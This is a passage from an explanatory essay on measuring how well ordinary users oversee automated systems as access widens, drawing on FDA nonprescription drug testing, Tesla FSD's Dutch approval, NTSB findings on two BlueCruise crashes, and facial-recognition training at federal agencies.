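Reweighting estimates what the early catch rate would have been if the early users had resembled the later ones. Suppose programmers accounted for 80 per cent of an agent's early use and caught 50 per cent of planted errors, while other people accounted for the rest and caught 20 per cent. The early average was 44 per cent. After the giveaway, programmers account for 30 per cent of use and the average is 24 per cent.

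Applying the early catch rates to the later mix of users gives an average of 29 per cent (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20). The changed mix of programmers and non-programmers therefore accounts for 15 points of the 20-point fall. The other 5 points come from something else, such as complacency, a change in the software or differences that the two categories don't capture. This calculation is a version of the split between composition and behaviour effects that holds the early catch rates fixed.

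The estimate depends on early non-programmers being similar to later ones, which is doubtful. Someone without a technical background who struggled through a complicated installation was probably more determined, and perhaps more knowledgeable, than someone who had a helper do it. Recording more about each user, such as age, relevant training and what they use the agent for, would help, but the company can't easily record motivation.

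Reweighting also needs enough early users of every kind. If none of them were retired, reweighting can't show how retired people would have done. Small groups make the result less precise. In the example, each early test of a non-programmer has to count 3.5 times and each test of a programmer 0.375 times. If the company ran 1,000 early tests in proportion to use, the result would be about as precise as one from 390 equally weighted tests.

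### Rolling out access at random

A staggered rollout can account for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose a company sells an agent in 40 cities and plans to make it free. It draws lots to decide which ten cities start free access each month from March to June. In April, 20 cities have free access and 20 are still waiting, and all 40 use the same software.

The company then averages the catch rate over all users in each set of cities, weighted by how much each person uses the agent, and compares the two averages. People who don't have the agent yet have no catch rate, so each city needs some paying users from the start. Testing those original users separately shows whether the lower price or the arrival of newcomers changed their behavior.

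The comparison works only if people in the waiting cities do not get free access through friends elsewhere and newcomers in one city do not affect overseers in another. A widely reported accident could break the second condition by making everyone more careful. The effect may also change with time. If newcomers are cautious for a month and then relax, a rollout that reaches every city quickly will capture mainly the cautious month, because no waiting cities will be left for comparison afterwards.

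If people in the same city tend to behave alike, the number of cities can matter more than the number of users. A million users in four cities could provide less evidence about the effect than 10,000 users in 40 cities.

### Offering a free trial at random

Another option is to offer a free trial to individual customers chosen at random. The company then compares all the customers who got the offer, including those who declined it, with those who didn't get it. Comparing people who accepted with people who declined would be a mistake, because these groups already differed before the trial. People who accept may be more interested in technology, more trusting of it, or safer drivers.

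Suppose 40 per cent of drivers would accept a free trial of driver assistance if offered one, and these are the more careful drivers. Without the software, they would have 20 crashes a year per 10,000 drivers, while those who would decline have 40. Suppose the software makes things worse and raises the acceptors' rate to 25. If nobody can get the software without an offer, the company would observe these rates:

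| Group | Crashes a year per 10,000 drivers |
|---|---|
| Offered the trial and accepted | 25 |
| Offered the trial and declined | 40 |
| Everyone offered the trial | 34 |
| Everyone not offered it | 32 |

Comparing everyone who was offered the software with everyone who was not correctly shows that the offer caused two extra crashes per 10,000 drivers. Since 40 per cent of those offered the software accepted it, using it caused five extra crashes per 10,000 acceptors (2 ÷ 0.4). Comparing acceptors with decliners wrongly makes the software appear to make driving much safer, because acceptors have 37.5 per cent fewer crashes.

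That last step assumes that the offer affects crashes only by getting people to use the software. That assumption would fail if the offer came with a safety video that also made people who declined it drive better. If some people without an offer bought the software, the company would divide by the difference between the two groups' rates of use, and would also have to assume that the offer didn't put anyone off using it.

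Crashes are rare, so such a trial has to be very large. Detecting a difference between 34 and 32 crashes per 10,000 drivers takes about 1.3 million drivers in each group. Tesla's late-2025 trial reached 1.5 million owners. Splitting them at random into two equal groups would have put 750,000 in each, too few to detect an effect this small.

Crash rates also measure the software and its overseers together. To isolate the overseers, a company can plant errors and compare how often users in each group catch them. Some people who aren't offered the product for free will pay for it, and most of them would presumably also have taken it for free. If the average catch rate is lower in the group with the free offer, the offer has lowered it, either by bringing in worse overseers or by making people less careful with something they didn't pay for. This test would need far fewer people than a study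 of crashes. Companies could also randomly offer several prices to see whether the catch rate falls steadily with the price or only when the product is free.

### How the United States tests drugs for open sale

When a drug moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale, buyers take over decisions that a doctor used to make or check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed detailed ways to test whether buyers can make these decisions themselves. A drug must stay on prescription if people can't use it safely without professional supervision. To show that they can, a manufacturer may have to study whether ordinary buyers understand the label, judge correctly whether the drug suits them, and use it properly.

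FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends testing the label on the general population, whether or not people are interested in the drug. The study should include enough people who read poorly, and researchers should test participants' reading instead of inferring it from their education. Participants answer questions about imaginary cases, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. Since anyone can guess a yes-or-no answer, researchers also ask an open question to check the reasoning.

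Before the study begins, the manufacturer sets a target for each of the most important messages, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be above the target, not just the average result. Suppose the target is 85 per cent, and 88 per cent of 400 people understand a warning. The interval runs from 84.8 to about 91 per cent, so the label narrowly fails.

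Understanding a label is different from applying it to oneself. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) covers studies in which people read the label and decide whether they could take the drug, given their own health. It describes several ways to score their decisions, including the share of all participants who decide correctly and, among those who shouldn't take the drug, the share who decide against it.

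These two scores can be very different. Suppose the drug is suitable for 900 of 1,000 participants, and all 1,000 decide to take it. Overall, 90 per cent have decided correctly, but none of the 100 people at risk have. An approval rate can hide failures in the same way, because most of an agent's commands are safe. The FDA suggests recruiting, where necessary, extra people who shouldn't take the drug. Like planting errors, this provides enough cases where a wrong decision matters.

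FDA acknowledges in both guides that neither study predicts what people will do at home. To find out, manufacturers can run an actual use study, which examines how people use the drug in practice.

FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a manufacturer propose an extra condition for buying or using a drug without a prescription if the label alone can't ensure that people choose and use it correctly. The manufacturer must then report failures of that condition to FDA. Under a similar rule for software, a company would have to report when people got access without completing the required training, as 15 Homeland Security Investigations employees did with Clearview.

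### What transfers to software

A software company could follow the same sequence. First, it could show ordinary people a permission prompt and ask what the command would do. Next, it could ask people whether the agent is suitable for their own computer, and recruit some who keep clients' medical records there. Then it could plant errors while people use the agent for their own work and measure how many they catch. Setting a minimum catch rate beforehand would stop the company from accepting whatever rate it found.

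FDA also lists a new target population among the reasons for a new self-selection study, even for a drug that people already take. The software equivalent would be testing again when a tool for programmers becomes available to everyone, even if the code has not changed. The EU's AI Act does not clearly require this retesting.

The comparison has limits. An agent may change every few weeks, while a tablet bought next year should be the same as the one studied. The tests for drugs also deal mostly with knowledge and judgement. Someone who correctly decides not to take a drug has avoided the danger, but an overseer has to keep looking for errors that may not appear for months. A study of software in use would therefore have to last long enough for people to become complacent, and four weeks may be too short.

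### Figures a company could publish

A company could make the effect of widening access visible with six figures, published for the months before and after the change:

| Figure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Share of total use | By joining date, by route of access (paid, free or default) and by relevant skill |
| Catch rate for planted errors | For the same groups, using each person's first test, with the number of tests and a 95% confidence interval |
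| Share of harmless test items refused | For the same groups |
| Dangerous errors by the machine per 1,000 uses | For the same groups, by software version |
| Harm from uncaught errors | Per 1,000 uses and in total, by severity |
| Users who left or switched off manual review | By joining date |

A company can report all of these figures without revealing anything about individual users. An outside auditor should be able to inspect the planted errors, because a company could otherwise raise its catch rate by planting easier ones.

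The company has to collect baseline figures before it widens access. Afterwards, it can still work out from its records who used the product earlier, but it can't use planted errors to test people who have since left, or test the rest as they were before the newcomers arrived.

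## Can tests, training or monitoring make up for less prepared users?

A company that finds its new users catching fewer errors can test people before they start, require training, monitor them while they oversee the machine, or change the product so that less depends on them. Tests and training mainly affect what people know, while monitoring mainly affects whether they pay attention. Any requirement strict enough to keep out poor overseers will also delay or exclude some good ones.

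### Two questions before the first drive

According to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026. It approved the system under UN Regulation 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance. Drivers have to complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can first switch the system on.

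The UN rules require carmakers to educate users about how such a system performs, so that they don't misunderstand or overestimate it, according to Developments Today's *Tesla's first European rollout comes with a built-in warning*. Tesla's tutorial explains the controls and the display, and InsideEVs reports that the quiz at the end has two questions. The driver has to recognise the display that shows FSD is active and say whether they are still responsible for driving safely while it is on.

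The question about the display is useful because a driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering itself can crash even when the software works correctly. The question about responsibility makes it harder for drivers to claim later that they didn't know they were responsible. But neither question covers how the software fails. A driver could answer both correctly without knowing that the car might pull away at a red light, or being able to recognise it when it happens.

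Two questions also can't separate drivers who barely understand the system from those who understand it well, since both will get full marks. If each question offered three answers, one in nine people who guessed would pass, and more would pass if they could try again. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggested that even people who tick a box to confirm an explanation may not act on it.

The quiz evidently keeps few people out, since nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas were using FSD within ten weeks. The subscription price of €99 a month probably kept out far more. A harder test could show drivers short films of the car in traffic and ask them to press a button when they would take over. That would measure whether they recognise the software's errors, but not whether they would be watching the road on a routine drive six months later.

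### Training before an account

Homeland Security Investigations has required facial recognition training since 2021, but 15 of its staff used Clearview before finishing the training. GAO reports that in June 2024 the agency began checking that people had completed the training before they could create a Clearview account, and that it now reviews training completion every year. If the check had been in place earlier and worked as intended, it would have prevented all 15 cases.

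In December 2023, the FBI began requiring all staff who use facial recognition services to complete training that follows guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group. FBI officials told GAO that the bureau's AI Ethics Council had reviewed the new policy. The council had previously approved the use of Clearview partly because it mistakenly believed that training was compulsory.

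Customs and Border Protection let its two facial recognition services expire and told staff to stop using them. It then created an online course for anyone who plans to use such a service in the future. The course covers how to compare facial features and why comparisons can be difficult.

GAO closed its recommendations on training once the agencies had these policies and procedures in place, without requiring evidence that trained staff reject more false matches. Radiologists and programmers who knew more about their task tended to catch more errors, but most of that knowledge came from years of work. A short course may add much less, and is unlikely to prevent automation bias. An agency could find out fairly cheaply whether its course works by testing staff on sets of faces before and after it, including some sets with no correct match. It would then compare their improvement with that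 of colleagues still waiting to take the course.

How much training is practical depends on who has to take it. The FBI used to recommend a 24-hour course, which takes three working days. Giving it to the bureau's 186 untrained Clearview users would have taken about 560 working days. An employer can insist on that, and it is a reasonable amount of time for an organisation that can arrest people on the strength of a match. Giving the same course to a million users of a free AI agent would take 24 million hours, and most of them would use another agent instead, so a company with a consumer product will usually settle for a tutorial.

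### How a car watches its driver

Monitoring can help people who know what to do but aren't paying attention. One example is Ford's BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the version in two crashed cars monitored the driver.

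A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument display. It also sounds a chime at the same time, or three seconds later if the driver is already looking at that display. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent and include a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes, either to about 6 miles per hour or to a complete stop.

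A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96 per cent of the time, without ever getting a warning.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at nearly 75 miles per hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. For most of the remaining time he looked at the central screen, probably at directions to a charging station. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the Honda, because the car in front of the Ford had just changed lanes to get around it.

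Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Mach-E's driver, who was probably also using a phone. The camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and Ford had not designed the system to detect drunkenness. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

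A better camera might not have been enough. At 75 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 130 metres to stop. At that speed, the car covers 130 metres in just under four seconds. A warning that comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds can therefore be too late, even if nothing resets the timer.

The San Antonio driver had become an overseer through free access, having bought the car new with three years of BlueCruise included. He was hardly a beginner, though, since the car had covered almost 12,000 miles. The NTSB blamed distraction caused by relying too much on the system. He may also not have known that above 65 miles per hour, the car's cruise control deliberately ignores stationary vehicles. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this, so even a driver who had studied it might not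 have known how much depended on watching the road.

In letters about the two crashes, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road, and give alerts early enough to keep such glances short. NTSB also asked Ford to make these changes in its new cars, but it cannot force either NHTSA or Ford to act.

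In San Antonio, a system that added up glances would have counted the driver as not watching the road for at least 4.6 of the last 5 seconds. The recording doesn't cover where he was looking before that, so we can't tell whether the system could have warned him in time.

### Do alerts make people watch?

Better monitoring helps only if drivers respond to it by paying attention. In the IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, alerts changed drivers' behaviour, but mainly because drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time. A camera that tracks drivers' eyes is harder to get around in this way, but it can only check where they are looking, and they may look at a red light without thinking about it.

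Temporarily locking out inattentive drivers might work better than a chime. According to RDW, Tesla's European system checks that drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands free to take the wheel, and those who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily lose access to it. This gives drivers a reason to pay attention before the next alert. It would also raise the average catch rate even if nobody improved, because the least attentive drivers would oversee the system less. Tesla's old Safety Score screened people before they got the software, whereas a lockout lets everyone start and excludes only those who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

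RDW's case for approving FSD relies heavily on this monitoring. In April 2026, it said that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance. By June, it had weakened this claim to "at least as safe" in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It gave no figures for either comparison. In April, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked RDW to publish a description of the monitoring, including how the car determines that a driver's hands are available and whether one hand is enough.

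Hand position matters because drivers have to intervene as well as watch the road. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management". It points out that drivers with their hands off the wheel first have to take hold of it, possibly while the software is turning it, and still watch the traffic. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research, told WardsAuto that taking over again is difficult after a long period of reduced engagement. A driver who watches attentively but grabs the wheel too late would still pass an eye-tracking check.

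The IIHS study had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show how much the alerts increased drivers' attention. A carmaker could test this by giving stricter alerts to half its drivers, chosen at random, while keeping the driving software the same for everyone. It could search the recordings from both groups for dangerous errors and compare how many each group corrected in time. It should also count how many drivers in each group stopped using the system. If too many false alerts drive away careful people, the remaining drivers could be less careful on average.

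### Reports every month

A regulator learns how ordinary customers supervise a system only after release, however well it tests the system beforehand. The UN rules require Tesla to report safety-critical incidents to RDW and to submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). For now, RDW requires the performance reports monthly. At the pace of the first ten weeks, Dutch drivers would have covered about 130 million kilometres with FSD before the first annual report. Monthly figures could also show whether drivers become less careful after a few weeks, which a yearly average would hide.

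RDW has published very little of what it receives. In June 2026 it announced that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) describes this as no serious incidents. But Tesla's figures for 10 April to 5 June, reported by Tesla North (2026), include three collisions with FSD on, so RDW evidently didn't consider every collision relevant.

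| Road | Distance with FSD | Collisions with FSD | Distance driven manually | Collisions driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

Tesla reported that cars using FSD had 3.5 times fewer collisions than cars driven manually. Part of that difference comes from the roads, because highways made up 70 per cent of the distance driven with FSD and only 51 per cent of the manual distance. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, there would have been about 8.4 collisions over the distance driven with FSD. There were three, 2.8 times fewer, and chance alone would produce a result that low only about 3 per cent of the time. But drivers chose when to use FSD and may have driven the most difficult stretches themselves.

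These figures are some evidence that adding many new overseers does not quickly lead to many more crashes. Tens of thousands of people began supervising FSD within weeks of each other, and they seem to have had fewer collisions with it than without it. But they were all new to the system, and in the Volvo study some drivers were cautious for two weeks and then relaxed. Figures for the autumn would be more informative, because by then these drivers would have used FSD for longer.

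RDW does not seem to have published any. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that in November RDW's type-approval manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said that no relevant incident had required RDW to intervene since April, and that it was monitoring the system almost in real time. This is weaker than the June statement, because there could have been relevant incidents in which RDW saw no need to intervene. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) notes that there were no figures for the distance driven or how often drivers had to take over.

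RDW says that commercially sensitive information from manufacturers limits what it can disclose. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is also sealed. In June the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, after Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

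RDW responded that, besides using Tesla's data, it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla collected and analysed its figures. This resolves some doubts about the software, but the FSD data in RDW's comparison came from test vehicles, not customers' cars. The monthly reports should therefore be the best evidence on how well ordinary Europeans supervise FSD. Eleven other EU countries have already approved FSD, and the committee that can extend the approval to the whole EU next meets on 15 December 2026.

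Such reports also depend on the carmaker knowing that its cars have crashed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and record whether the system was on and which alerts the driver received.

Monitoring after release doesn't exclude any users, but drivers and the people around them bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. It also doesn't help anyone catch more of the system's errors unless the regulator or the company acts on the results.

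### Relying less on the user

A company can also limit what the system may do, so that a missed error causes less harm. In November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD can exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Traficom had pointed out in June that the wider margin allowed intentional speeding.

On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the change lowers the maximum setting from 75 to 55. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a driver needs about 62 metres to stop from 75 but 40 metres from 55. This helps a beginner as much as an expert, without anyone having to find out which of them is driving. The drawback is that a car can disrupt traffic by driving too slowly when the software misreads a speed limit, which is partly why Tesla had defended the wider margin.

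BlueCruise had looser limits. Hands-free mode worked only on mapped motorways and up to 80 miles per hour, but it stayed available in roadworks with a reduced speed limit. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the Philadelphia driver sooner, or make the crash less severe, if the car had been travelling at 45 miles per hour instead of 72. The agency asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict how far the cruise control can exceed the speed limit.

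Automatic emergency braking is a second line of defence, much like the model that reviews Claude Code's actions. The objection is that relying on a second line of defence only moves the safety claim from the user to another component, which then needs its own evidence. In San Antonio, emergency braking was on but did nothing. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. Setting them to brake at lower confidence would cause more unnecessary braking, which can be dangerous on a busy motorway.

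An average catch rate for the second component isn't enough to answer the objection, which depends on its catch rate for the errors that everything else misses. Suppose a car's cruise control fails to respond to 1,000 hazards and the driver deals with 800 of them. If emergency braking handles 90 per cent of the remaining 200, only 20 lead to a crash. But if emergency braking uses the same camera and radar as the cruise control, it may miss many of the same hazards. If it handles only 30 per cent of those 200, 140 lead to a crash.

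This evidence is at least much easier to get for a machine than for a changing group of people. Engineers can drive a car towards a stationary target at night a hundred times, and the result will still hold when a million new customers buy the same car. The NTSB notes that a new federal safety standard covers situations like those in the two BlueCruise crashes. But braking tests can't show whether drivers will watch the road less because they expect the car to brake. To find that out, a carmaker would still have to measure the drivers' catch rate.
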